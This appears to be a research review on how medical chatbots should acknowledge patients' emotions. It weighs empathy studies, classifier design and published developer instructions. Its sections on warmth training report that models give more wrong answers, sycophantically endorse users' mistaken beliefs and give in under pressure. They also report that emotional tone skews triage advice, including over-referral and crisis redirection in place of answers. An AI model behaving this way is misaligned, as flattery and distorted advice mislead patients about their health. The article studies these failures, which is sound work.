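Jafarnia and colleagues collected replies over an overlapping period and found the chatbots too cold when patients stated no distress. This seems to conflict with the result from Burns and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Burns and colleagues counted whether compassion appeared, while the medical students in the Jafarnia study judged how emotionally responsive the reply was. A stock sympathetic opening would count as compassion for Burns and colleagues but might get a low rating from the students. If that explains the difference, chatbots in 2025 had the drawbacks of both defaults, because they expressed sympathy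 in nearly every reply but too little of it where it mattered. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for a 2026 model.

### Wanted and unwanted support

The threshold rule requires knowing how patients are affected when a reply matches what they wanted and when it doesn't. Measuring these effects would take an experiment that varies both what patients want and the reply they get. Most experiments vary only the reply.

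*Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (Liu and Sundar, 2018) describes two experiments with a chatbot that gave health advice about a sensitive personal issue. In the first, 158 people read a dialogue between the chatbot and a user. In the second, 88 people chatted with it themselves. The chatbot gave advice either alone or with one of three kinds of empathic expression, and people preferred the empathic versions.

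According to Penn State's *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers*, "I am sorry to hear that" and "I understand your anxiety about the situation" worked best, while the more detached "That issue can be quite disturbing" did not quite work. Liu said most participants did not believe machines could have emotions and seemed to take the phrases as courtesies. Those who thought machines might have emotions reacted negatively. The result could therefore change as people's beliefs about AI change, and chatbots are much more convincing now than they were in 2018.

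Kim, Kim and Chung (2026), in *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing?*, came closer to varying the need as well. They compared three chatbot styles (no empathy, expressing understanding, and expressing shared feeling) for stigmatised and non-stigmatised illnesses. People viewed the chatbot without empathy most favourably for stigmatised illnesses, but expressing understanding was more effective for the others. Expressing shared feeling made the chatbot seem less authentic, which lowered satisfaction and willingness to use it again.

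This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Sundar, whose participants liked sympathy in a conversation about a sensitive issue. A sensitive issue may not be stigmatised, and attitudes may have changed in eight years. Still, an embarrassing topic is not a safe reason to add sympathy by default, because some people may prefer a chatbot that treats their problem as ordinary.

In their role-play experiment, Zheng and colleagues also varied both the type of problem and the wording of the reply. Empathic wording lengthened people's messages by about the same amount whether the problem was general, sensitive or related to mental health. But longer messages don't show that people wanted the sympathy, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that some of the extra text was politeness. They suggest quick, clear explanations for sensitive problems and more compassion for mental health problems, but did not test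 whether patients would prefer this.

In all of these experiments, the researchers used the topic to determine what a person needed. But two people with the same illness can want different things, so the topic is a poor guide to what each person wants.

Vlahovic and colleagues studied this more directly in *Support matching and satisfaction in an online breast cancer support community* (2014), collecting judgments of what support people sought in their messages, what they received, and how satisfied they then seemed. The team, led by Robert Kraut at Carnegie Mellon University, also used software to classify 1.5 million messages from a breast cancer support site over six years. According to their project report on the grant database Grantome, people who had asked a question were happier afterwards if they received information, but not if they received emotional support. People who had sought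 emotional support were equally satisfied with either.

Taken at face value, this suggests that unneeded sympathy is the worse error, the opposite of the assumption behind the 25% threshold. The project report gives an example of each kind of message. One woman asked whether her swollen, painful armpit was a form of lymphedema. Another described three suspicious spots on a scan and wrote that, since her grandmother had died of breast cancer at 47, "I am scared to death." The findings suggest that sympathy without an answer would have let the first woman down, and that the second would have welcomed a factual reply.

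There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to a medical chatbot. First, the researchers think that people seeking comfort were satisfied with information because any reply showed that someone in the community cared about them. A chatbot replies to everybody, so its reply isn't a sign that anyone cares, and a bare fact from it may comfort the second woman much less. Second, the first woman's disappointment would come mostly from not getting an answer, and a chatbot that explains lymphedema and adds a kind sentence has still answered her. The result is a strong reason never to offer sympathy in place of information, but only weak evidence about the downsides of offering both.

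The study was also observational, so people who received different kinds of replies may have differed in other ways, and the software inferred their satisfaction from what they wrote next. A better test would ask patients whether they wanted acknowledgment, then randomly assign them replies that either included or left out one sentence of acknowledgment but were otherwise identical. We could then estimate u from the drop in satisfaction when patients got acknowledgment they didn't want, and m from the drop when they didn't get acknowledgment they wanted.

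### A reasonable default

Until someone runs that test, how much harm each mistake does is a matter of judgment. Complaints about sympathy are mostly about stock phrases, claims to know what the patient feels, and sympathy that displaces an answer. A short emotional reaction that refers to something the patient wrote, followed by a full answer, avoids most of these problems. It probably does little harm when it isn't needed, whereas a frightened patient who gets only facts may take in fewer of them. A threshold somewhat below 50% is therefore sensible for emotional reactions. The threshold for interpretations should be above 50%, because a wrong guess about someone's state of mind can insult or alarm them.

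This reasoning gives different answers for the messages already described. Many readers would think that the patient who has been trying to conceive and doubts her test report is anxious, so a brief kind sentence is worth the risk. The case for sympathy is weaker in the message about the husband's liver enzymes. If 30% of readers would want it there, the message passes a 25% threshold, but not the 40% threshold that applies when kind words make up for only half the harm of missing the emotion. Unless the chatbot can write something better than a stock phrase, it should go straight to the enzymes.

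The threshold for acknowledging emotion should also depend on the subject. Metastatic cancer is a reason to lower it, because overlooking a patient's distress could hurt more. If Kim and colleagues are right, a stigmatised condition may be a reason to raise it.

A chatbot can also ask what the patient wants. One woman in the German focus groups said she would find a reply such as "what do you need right now?" empathetic in itself. When the service's physicians tried out the chat with 18 users, the users generally welcomed the physicians' questions as a sign of interest, although one was asked so many that they lost track of the conversation. Asking a single question after the medical answer avoids most of that problem, and a patient who never writes again still gets the answer.

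Users could also state their preference in advance. ChatGPT already lets them adjust its warmth. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), some participants wanted control over how empathic a chatbot is, partly because warmth led them to disclose more than they thought safe. One participant liked chatbots to be empathic but added that "it can't be too empathic", and could not say where the limit should be.

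A setting like this describes what a person usually wants. Someone who turned down the warmth while working on spreadsheets may still want some kindness on the day of a diagnosis. The setting should therefore raise the threshold for acknowledging emotions, say from 40% to 70%, without switching acknowledgment off. Most unclear messages from that user would then get only an informational answer, but "I'm terrified about my recent diagnosis of cancer" would still get an acknowledgment as well.

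## Writing the acknowledgment and keeping the medical answer correct

When a message calls for acknowledgment, the remaining decisions are what the acknowledgment should say, how long it should be and where it should go in the reply. The medical answer also needs care, because models trained to sound warmer have given more wrong answers in experiments, and a patient's emotional wording can change a model's advice.

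### The framework's sample replies

Randhawa and colleagues wrote six short replies to illustrate their labels. Four acknowledge the patient and two only inform.

| Patient's message | Label illustrated | Acknowledgment in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Eye floaters, pain in several places, feeling "depressed and anxious like never before" | Emotional reaction, stated need | "multiple symptoms while feeling depressed and anxious must be overwhelming" |
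| A son's headaches have lasted a week despite medication | Emotional reaction, implied need | A remark about what it must be like when a child's headaches persist |
| Something still feels stuck in the throat after a tonsil infection | No emotional reaction | None |
| "Extremely anxious" about coming surgery | Interpretation, stated need | What could happen in surgery "is weighing heavily" on the patient |
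| A medication isn't working: "Is there something I'm doing wrong?" | Interpretation, implied need | A remark about the patient wondering if they are "somehow at fault" |
| A vein still hurts six hours after a knock to the wrist | No interpretation | None |

In the replies about the throat and the wrist, every sentence is an explanation or an instruction.

The reply to the depressed patient also gives advice, after one sentence of acknowledgment. Without that sentence it would be a polite informational answer, though taking the patient's feelings seriously also affected the advice, which covers sleep and mood and suggests that a mental health referral may help. The reply is weaker on the rest of the message, and its kind opening doesn't make up for failing to explain the floaters or the "tiny flare" on the patient's brain scan.

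The first two replies are supposed to show emotional reactions, but "must be overwhelming" is closer to an interpretation because it describes what the patient feels and why. Sharma and colleagues gave a very similar phrase, "This must be terrifying," as an example of a strong interpretation. The guess is small for the depressed patient, who had already described their feelings, but the parent had mentioned none. "I'm sorry the medication hasn't helped your son" would be just as kind without guessing how the parent feels.

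When a message calls only for an emotional reaction, a few kind words about a fact in the message are enough. When it calls only for an interpretation, the reply should show that the advice accounts for the patient's circumstances, as in the earlier example of the person who had moved to a new state and had no doctor.

One sentence can often express an emotional reaction and show an understanding of what the patient feels. The iCliniq patient with a one-sided headache wrote, "I am scared of brain tumor." A reply could begin, "I'm sorry this headache has left you scared of a brain tumour." "I'm sorry" is the emotional reaction, and the rest names the fear and its cause. The doctor's explanation of why sinusitis was more likely could then follow unchanged.

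One sentence of acknowledgment is usually enough. A second may be worth adding if the patient has described two separate troubles, such as an illness and a bereavement. There seems to be no experiment on the best length, but each extra sentence delays the answer and adds another chance to guess wrong about how the patient feels.

### Rewriting "completely understandable"

Chatbots tend to open with the same phrases. *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information* (Christiansen, Eriksson and Fagerström, 2026) compares how four chatbots answered the same message in early 2025. Christiansen, a specialist nurse, played a 53-year-old gay man with prostate cancer. The man expected radiotherapy or surgery, probably with hormone therapy. He was concerned about his sex life afterwards and asked for help thinking it through.

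ChatGPT and Copilot both told him it was "completely understandable to be concerned about how treatment might affect your sex life". Gemini's version was nearly identical.

The sentence does repeat his concern. But it would suit almost anyone facing treatment for prostate cancer, and it leaves out that he didn't yet know which treatment he would have. It also passes judgment on his worry, which he hadn't asked for. As the man in the German focus groups feared, a patient may take such approval as a sign that the danger is real. A better opening would be:

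"It sounds hard to plan for your sex life when you don't yet know whether you'll have surgery or radiotherapy. Let's go through what each one tends to change, and then what hormone therapy adds."

The first sentence now depends on what he wrote, and the second starts giving the help he asked for. "It sounds" also marks the first sentence as a guess, so if the choice of treatment doesn't trouble him, he can say so without contradicting a statement about his own feelings.

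The same approach works for other messages:

| What the patient wrote | Tells the patient what they feel | Leaves room for correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing seems to be helping." | "You must be losing hope." | "It sounds as though you've already tried a lot." |
| "Is there something I'm doing wrong?" | "You're blaming yourself." | "You may be wondering whether you caused this." |
| A son has a fever of 102.9°F | "You must be terrified." | "If the number itself is worrying you, here is what it means." |

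A chatbot doesn't need tentative wording when the patient has named the feeling. A patient who writes "I'm terrified" and gets the reply "It sounds as though you might be a little anxious" may conclude that nobody read the message.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots handle pressure from users, sets similar rules. A reply fails if it ignores a relevant feeling the user shared, or if it invents, exaggerates or dismisses one. Calling a frustrated user "traumatized" would fail. The acknowledgment can be brief, but one sympathetic phrase is not enough if later replies ignore what the user disclosed. These rules are based on research into human conversation, so they are not direct evidence of what patients want from a chatbot.

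Models may write less fitting acknowledgments when the patient only hints at a feeling. For a bachelor's thesis, *The Effect of Emotional Explicitness on Cognitive and Affective Empathy*, Uzun (2026) gave two small open models pairs of messages that described the same situation, one naming the emotion and the other leaving it unnamed. Readers rated the replies as more understanding and warmer when the message named the emotion. This may partly be because naming it made it easier for readers to see that the reply fitted.

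### Before the advice, except in an emergency

In an ordinary reply, the acknowledgment should usually come first. If a very anxious patient has trouble taking in information, kind words at the end come too late to help. No one seems to have tested whether the same sentence works better at the beginning or the end of a medical reply, so this is a reasonable convention rather than a finding. It makes sense to put the answer first when it removes the fear, such as when a biopsy found no cancer.

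Emergencies need a different order. In one of the EAF's examples, the writer's father has severe chest pains and is short of breath, and the writer asks whether it could be a heart attack. The framework calls for an emotional reaction here, because of both the symptoms and the close relation. Even so, the reply should begin with what to do:

"Call your local emergency number now. Chest pain with shortness of breath can be a heart attack. Have your father sit down and rest, and ask the call handler whether he should take aspirin. Stay with him. I'm sorry you're both facing this."

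Clinical guidance on where to put sympathy in a written emergency reply is hard to find, so the case for this order comes from comparing the two possible mistakes. A frightened person may read only the first line before acting. If that line is sympathetic, it could delay the call, whereas leaving out sympathy does relatively little harm. The last sentence in the example could be left out.

A chatbot should use the medical facts to judge whether a message is an emergency, so a calm message about chest pain needs the same first line as a frightened one. In messages about suicide, the medical facts are harder to separate from the emotion because the feeling is itself the danger. A few words of acknowledgment probably belong right beside the crisis number.

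### Whether a chatbot can honestly say sorry

One objection is that a chatbot that says it is sorry is claiming a feeling it doesn't have. Randhawa and colleagues write that language models lack authentic emotional experience, so patients may find the comfort hollow or manipulative. They also worry that patients who believe the warmth is real might become attached to the chatbot or tell it things they would otherwise keep private. They propose letting clinicians decide how and when a reply expresses empathy.

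A drafted "I'm sorry" works if the clinician reads it and means it, because it is then true. If the clinician sends the draft unread, the patient will believe that someone felt sorry when nobody did. When a chatbot answers patients directly, no clinician reads the message or means what it says.

An acknowledgment doesn't have to claim that the chatbot feels anything. "It sounds hard to plan for your sex life when you don't yet know which treatment you'll have" describes the patient's situation, and it is equally accurate whoever writes it. An interpretation can still claim too much, as "I understand how you feel" does by asserting an inner state without giving evidence of it. Getting the details of the patient's situation right is more convincing.

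A chatbot can also react to a patient's emotions without claiming to have feelings. "Four months is a long time to be in pain" is kind, and it can be true even if the chatbot feels nothing. "I'm heartbroken to hear this" is false if the chatbot has no feelings. "I'm sorry to hear that" falls in between, since many people treat it as a courtesy, as most participants in Liu and Sundar's experiments seemed to.

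The experiments by Seitz and by Kim and colleagues fit this distinction fairly well, since chatbots seemed less authentic when they claimed to feel something. Repetition may cause a similar problem, because a patient who writes every day will soon recognise a stock opening. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept diaries about using language models while seeking healthcare, and some felt that formulaic replies lacked sincerity, which reduced their trust.

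Some versions of the objection still apply however carefully the reply is worded. Christiansen and colleagues draw on a Nordic nursing tradition that treats caring as an ethical relationship involving responsibility and dignity. On that view, a chatbot can imitate care but can't provide it. This is a good reason not to describe the chatbot as caring, but a much weaker reason for its reply to ignore a patient's fear.

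### Training models to be warm

The best-known evidence that warmth can harm accuracy is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct.

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to keep its meaning and factual accuracy, and the researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warmer replies, a process called warmth training. All five models are from 2024 and are much less capable than those available now.

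The researchers tested each model before and after training on four sets of questions with known answers. For the medical set, MedQA, they turned exam questions into messages of the kind a user might send, such as one about "my brother, a 15-year-old". The warm models made more errors on all four sets:

| Question set | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 8.6 points |
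| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 4.9 points |

On the medical questions, this means eight to nine more wrong answers per hundred. The average increase, after adjusting for the model and the question set, was 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

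The researchers then added a personal remark to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. These figures cover all four question sets, not just the medical one.

Warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a medical example. Most models will confirm that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack. A warm model instead began, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack," and added that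 coughing can sometimes bring relief.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b, the smallest, did worse on knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were about 16% shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

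In the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a direct, emotionally neutral ("cold") style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If any training on these conversations damaged the models, the cold versions should have got worse too.

They also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, without further training. Accuracy often fell, but by less than it did with training, and not consistently across models and question sets. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated a wrong belief.

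### A challenge to the warmth explanation

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the training itself. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations, nearly ten times as many, and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Accuracy on MedQA fell by almost the same amount either way:

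| Model | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 58% | 59% |

With 500 questions, a one-point difference is only five answers. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, general conversations and short factual questions. When they trained the same models on warm replies to questions more like those in the tests, MedQA accuracy stayed within two points of its starting level.

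This is strong evidence that warmth wasn't the main cause in these small models, but it doesn't explain why three larger models mostly kept their accuracy after cold training on the same kind of conversations. Cold training is an imperfect control, though, because a terse, direct style could itself help a model get facts right, which would hide some damage from the training. Shi and colleagues' comparison, which left the original replies unchanged, needs to be repeated on the larger models.

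Shi and colleagues found that, after warm training on the better-matched questions, all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A model that can give the correct medical answer may still fail to maintain it when a user wants to hear something else.

Their results for prompts are just as mixed. A prompt asking for warmth everywhere cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical reasoning questions from 43% to 22%, but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%. A developer can't assume a warm prompt is harmless just because it worked well with another model or on another task.

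### Adding one sentence to a finished answer

None of these experiments tested adding one sentence of acknowledgment to an otherwise unchanged answer. The researchers changed how the models wrote all their replies, including replies to people who had expressed no feeling. If the wording of a medical answer stays the same, a kind sentence above it can't make the answer less accurate. But the sentence itself could be wrong, for example by promising that everything will be fine.

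An opening acknowledgment can change the medical answer that follows, because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. If a reply begins with "You're right to be worried," the advice may be more alarming than it would otherwise have been. It is safer to write the medical answer first and then add the acknowledgment above it, leaving the answer unchanged.

Rewriting a reply to make it more polite can remove useful details. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares pairs of replies to the same question, one more polite than the other. In one pair, written for a person with afternoon headaches, the plainer reply mentions caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes. The more polite reply recognises how frustrating the headaches must be and gives similar advice, but names neither cause. The more polite replies in these pairs tended to be less specific.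 Both headache replies are sound, but someone who has just given up coffee would learn more from the plainer one.

The acknowledgment should also recognise the patient's feeling without endorsing a mistaken belief. Suppose someone worn out by a ten-day cold is sure that antibiotics will cure it. The chatbot can safely say "Ten days of this sounds exhausting", but if it says "You're right to want something stronger", it will have to contradict itself when it explains that antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds.

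Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. The models tended to give in. When told to prioritise accuracy, they tended to become cold and dismissive instead, so that instruction alone is not a complete solution.

### When the patient's tone changes the advice

The way a patient writes may make the medical answer wrong, even if the acknowledgment is well written. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patient descriptions in a more emotional or colloquial style, or with more hedging and anxiety. Five language models and ten physicians then judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The physicians' majority verdict on the original description served as the correct answer.

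GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate on the original descriptions, slightly better than the individual physicians at 90.5%. Its accuracy fell 10.1 points with the emotional or colloquial style. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points, while MedGemma-27B, a medical model with a lower starting score, never lost more than 3.6.

A rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. These averages also include rewrites that changed or removed the patient's gender, so they don't isolate the effect of tone.

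Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. A model may therefore refer a frightened patient for tests it would not suggest to a calmer patient with the same symptoms, and the frightened patient may take the referral as proof that something is wrong. One participant in *More than Decision Support* wanted advice on care at home, but the model "kept telling me to see a doctor right away".

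Shi and colleagues found a different failure when they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. Desperate remarks hurt performance most. Scores on MedQA's multiple-choice questions changed by no more than 4 points for any model tested, so the emotion seems to have affected how the models handled open questions more than it affected their medical knowledge.

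A chatbot can be more supportive without becoming much less accurate. *DischargeSim* (2025) simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital and found that models gave more supportive replies to anxious patients than to calm ones, while scores for factual accuracy and completeness stayed fairly stable. Small models tended to overreact to emotion, and larger ones were steadier. A medical chatbot should give anxious patients more support while keeping its answers accurate and complete, although this may be harder with real patients than with simulated ones.

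A patient's fear should usually change the acknowledgment but not the medical advice, unless the emotion is itself a symptom. The patient with eye floaters who felt "depressed and anxious like never before" and couldn't sleep needed different advice from someone who had only the floaters and the pain. A model that ignored the emotion to keep its medical answer accurate would have missed part of the illness.

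## Building the judgment into a medical chatbot

Developers have three main ways to build a chatbot that responds to a patient's fear without letting the fear distort the medical advice. They can use a separate program, called a classifier, to label each message before the model replies. They can also write the criteria into the model's instructions, or train the model on example replies that show good judgment.

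| Method | What it needs | How it tends to fail | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Several hundred messages with labels from people | A wrong label leads to a wrong reply, especially for messages unlike those it learned from | Every label, and the error rate on messages people have labelled |
| Written instructions | Clear criteria and contrasting examples | The model follows them unevenly or finds reasons for sympathy everywhere | The wording, but not whether the model follows it |
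| Training on example replies | Many good replies, to plain messages as well as frightened ones | Warmth spreads to messages that don't need it, or accuracy falls | Only the finished replies |

Developers can combine these methods. A language model given written criteria can serve as the classifier, as GPT-4o did when it labelled messages for the EAF study.

### How the EAF classifier works

Randhawa and colleagues built their classifiers from RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model that analyses text but doesn't write replies. It has about 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it tiny by current standards. They trained one copy to judge whether a message calls for an emotional reaction and another to judge whether it calls for an interpretation. Each copy handles a message in four steps:

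1. RoBERTa splits the message into words and pieces of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context.
2. A small added layer gives each piece a score between −1 and 1, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. The classifier uses these weights to average the lists into a single list for the whole message.
4. A final layer turns that list into a score for yes and a score for no, and the higher score becomes the label.

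Because the scores in the second step are limited, no piece can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In the iCliniq message about a headache, which has about 100 other words, the six words "I am scared of brain tumor" could therefore receive at most about 30% of the total weight. The classifier can still detect the fear, because RoBERTa has already mixed some information from each word into the numbers for the others. But this mixing also makes the weights an unreliable guide to which words determined the label.

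For each question, the researchers trained and tested the classifier only on messages that their two human labellers had labelled the same way. This left 981 messages for emotional reactions and 898 for interpretations. They used 75% for training, 5% for checks during development and 20% for the final test, so the tests contained roughly 196 and 180 messages. Training each classifier took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Most of the work is therefore in the labelling, which took two people about a month.

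The researchers also trained the same kind of classifier on 8,000 other messages that GPT-4o had labelled and tested it on the messages from the human set.

### What the scores mean

The main measure is macro-F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of the classifier's yes labels that were correct. Recall is the share of the true yes messages that it found. F1 is high only when both are high:

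F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for yes and the F1 for no. It is useful because it gives a low score to a program that always answers yes. In the test for emotional reactions, 52% of the messages were yes, so such a program would have a precision of 0.52, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.68 for yes. Its F1 for no would be 0, because it would never identify a message that needed only information. Its macro-F1 would therefore be 0.34, although it would be right about half the time.

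| Method | Emotional reactions | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on labels the two people agreed on | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression, trained on the same labels | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4o's labels | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| o1, given only a definition | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Random guessing | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Always yes | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The best classifier was also right on 92% of the messages for emotional reactions and 87% for interpretations, making roughly 16 and 23 mistakes respectively. These scores come from a single training run and a small test. Sampling error alone could put the true accuracy for emotional reactions between about 88% and 96%.

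Logistic regression, a much simpler method, counts words and phrases of up to three words, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and adds up the evidence for yes or no. Its score of 0.84 suggests that much of the judgment on these messages depends on recognisable wording. It makes about eight more mistakes per hundred messages than RoBERTa on emotional reactions, but a developer can print the weight of every phrase and see, for example, whether "my son" counts too heavily. A small clinic might accept some loss of accuracy to be able to check this.

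GPT-4o's labels were less useful for training than the human labels, even though there were about eleven times as many of them. The comparison favours the human labels because the test measured agreement with the same two people who produced them. Still, GPT-4o labelled emotional reactions as needed far more often than either person did, and a classifier trained on its labels probably does the same.

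### Messages the test left out

The test left out the contested messages, which are the ones a chatbot most needs help with. They made up 24% of the total for emotional reactions and 31% for interpretations.

Whatever the classifier says about a contested message, it will agree with one person and disagree with the other. Averaged over the two people, it therefore matches them on exactly half of these messages. If it also matches them on 92% of the rest, its overall agreement on emotional reactions is:

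(0.757 × 0.92) + (0.243 × 0.50) = 0.82

The same calculation for interpretations gives 76%. Both figures are still higher than the agreement between the two people, but well below the headline scores.

The average could also hide that a classifier matches one person's standards more closely than the other's. The linguist was more inclined to see a need for warmth, so a classifier that labeled every contested message as needing it would match her labels on about 88% of all messages and the computer scientist's on about 76%. Which result is better depends on whose judgment is closer to what patients want, and we can't tell that from the labels.

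The labels that the two people agreed on were also sometimes wrong about serious conditions, and a classifier that learns from them may repeat those mistakes while scoring well.

Leaving out contested messages also makes it harder to use a threshold for doubtful cases. A developer could convert the classifier's two scores into a probability and compare it with a threshold of, say, 40%. But the classifier never learned from messages that divided readers, so it may be far too confident about them. Randhawa and colleagues recommend models that learn each labeller's judgments separately and can estimate how much readers would disagree. They also cite jury learning, in which a developer chooses whose perspectives count. A cancer service, for example, could give more weight to labels from people who have had cancer. Either method would need many more than two labellers.

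The classifier is also limited because it processes one message at a time. A patient may write that she is terrified of her biopsy result and then ask, "How long does the lab take?" On its own, the second message is a factual question. A chatbot that holds conversations would need a classifier trained on them.

### From the label to the reply

A classifier works well in a system that writes the medical answer first. If both labels are no, the system sends the answer as it is. If either is yes, it has the model write one suitable sentence and places it above the answer, except in an emergency. Because the medical answer is already written, a labelling mistake affects only the kindness of the reply.

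OpenAI has used a related approach in ChatGPT. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in 2025 a router sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. After OpenAI trained its faster GPT-5 Instant to handle these messages equally well, the router sent some of them to that model instead. The router chose which model would reply, whereas the EAF's labels concern what the reply should contain. A router that looks for acute distress would also probably miss a patient who is mildly worried about a test report.

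### Instructions with and without criteria

The low scores for o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, come from a test that used very brief instructions. Randhawa and colleagues gave it a one-sentence definition of an emotional reaction or an interpretation and asked whether the reply needed one. They told it to "think carefully and be consistent" but gave no cues or examples.

On emotional reactions, o1 did worse than random guessing. The published scores suggest that it said yes to most messages. For interpretations, it was right 62% of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 0.53, and such a gap usually means that a classifier strongly favours one answer. On both questions, the F1 average weighted towards the more common answer, yes, was slightly higher than macro-F1, so o1 must have done better on yes than on no. A model asked only whether a message needs some warmth may nearly always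 answer yes.

GPT-4o, which received the full criteria with examples, matched the people on 81% of messages for emotional reactions and 83% for interpretations, counting only messages where the people agreed on both questions. This suggests that the criteria help, but the model differed as well as the instructions. A fair test would give one model both sets of instructions, which is easy because Randhawa and colleagues published them in full.

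Both results are for old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and a current model might do much better with only a definition. Still, the scores are a reason to test brief instructions before relying on them.

A developer could turn the EAF and the evidence on its weaker cues into a short set of instructions:

"If the patient states a feeling, acknowledge it in one sentence. If they don't state one but describe a serious illness or write about a close relative, you may add a few kind words, but don't tell them how they feel. If they only ask for facts or describe a minor symptom, just answer. Pain, uncertainty and medical words do not show distress by themselves."

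Pairs of similar messages, such as the headache message with and without the sentence about a brain tumour, would make this clearer. The examples also have to be consistent with the rules, and those in the EAF's instructions to GPT-4o weren't always.

### What developers tell their own models

The large developers publish some of the instructions they give their models, which require good judgment about emotion but include few criteria for it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition calls for shorter answers to "a simple question with a factual answer," more detail where a subject needs sensitivity, and "frank, genuine friendliness, rather than veering saccharine or lapsing into therapy speak."

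One of its examples, which is useful for medical replies, involves a user who is still grieving a year after their father's death and thinks their friends are tired of hearing about it. OpenAI gives a good reply and a bad one, and both begin with condolences. The good one then explains that grief often lasts longer than people expect. The bad one tells the user to keep dwelling on it or move forward, and OpenAI faults it for ignoring the user's emotional state. By this standard, a reply that opens with sympathy still fails if the rest of it is careless about the person's feelings.

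In another example, a user says they feel a bit sad. OpenAI rejects both a reply in which the model pretends to be sad too and one in which it only says that it is a language model without feelings.

The examples in OpenAI's document include grief, which calls for acknowledgment, and a question about the capital of France, which doesn't. They offer little help in deciding how to answer someone who calmly asks whether months of numbness could be multiple sclerosis. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its release notes concern teenagers, false premises, and being clear about what a model can do.

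Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes system prompts for its own apps. One of them, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, calls for a warm tone and for "knowing when to focus on emotions or practicalities". A medical chatbot needs to make this judgment, but the prompt doesn't explain how. Its section on medical guidance covers only doses of children's medicines. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a feverish son, the model has detailed rules about checking the label but only general advice about the parent's worry.

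Under other rules, the model should generally avoid quoting or paraphrasing the user, because this can seem rude, and avoid reflecting painful feelings back in a way that amplifies them. Both rules are good reasons to keep an acknowledgment short. But an acknowledgment often has to repeat some detail from the message to show that it fits, so a model that followed the first rule too strictly might fall back on a generic phrase such as "I'm sorry you're going through this."

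The prompt puts the wellbeing of someone in distress or crisis ahead of the task, because "a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm". This is sensible for a suicidal user. But a clear answer may be best for the wellbeing of a patient who is anxious about a blood test, so the developer of a medical chatbot should specify where ordinary worry ends and crisis begins.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), written for an older model, includes a rule against making claims about a user's mental state. This would rule out saying "You must be terrified" to a parent who mentioned only a fever, but should still allow the model to acknowledge fear that a patient has stated.

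Instructions can also differ between models from the same company. In an analysis of Claude prompts from early 2026, the commentator jsynowiec noted that Haiku, a smaller model, was instructed to offer emotional support alongside medical information, while Opus and Sonnet were instructed to give accurate information. Two patients with the same question could have received different replies because they used different models.

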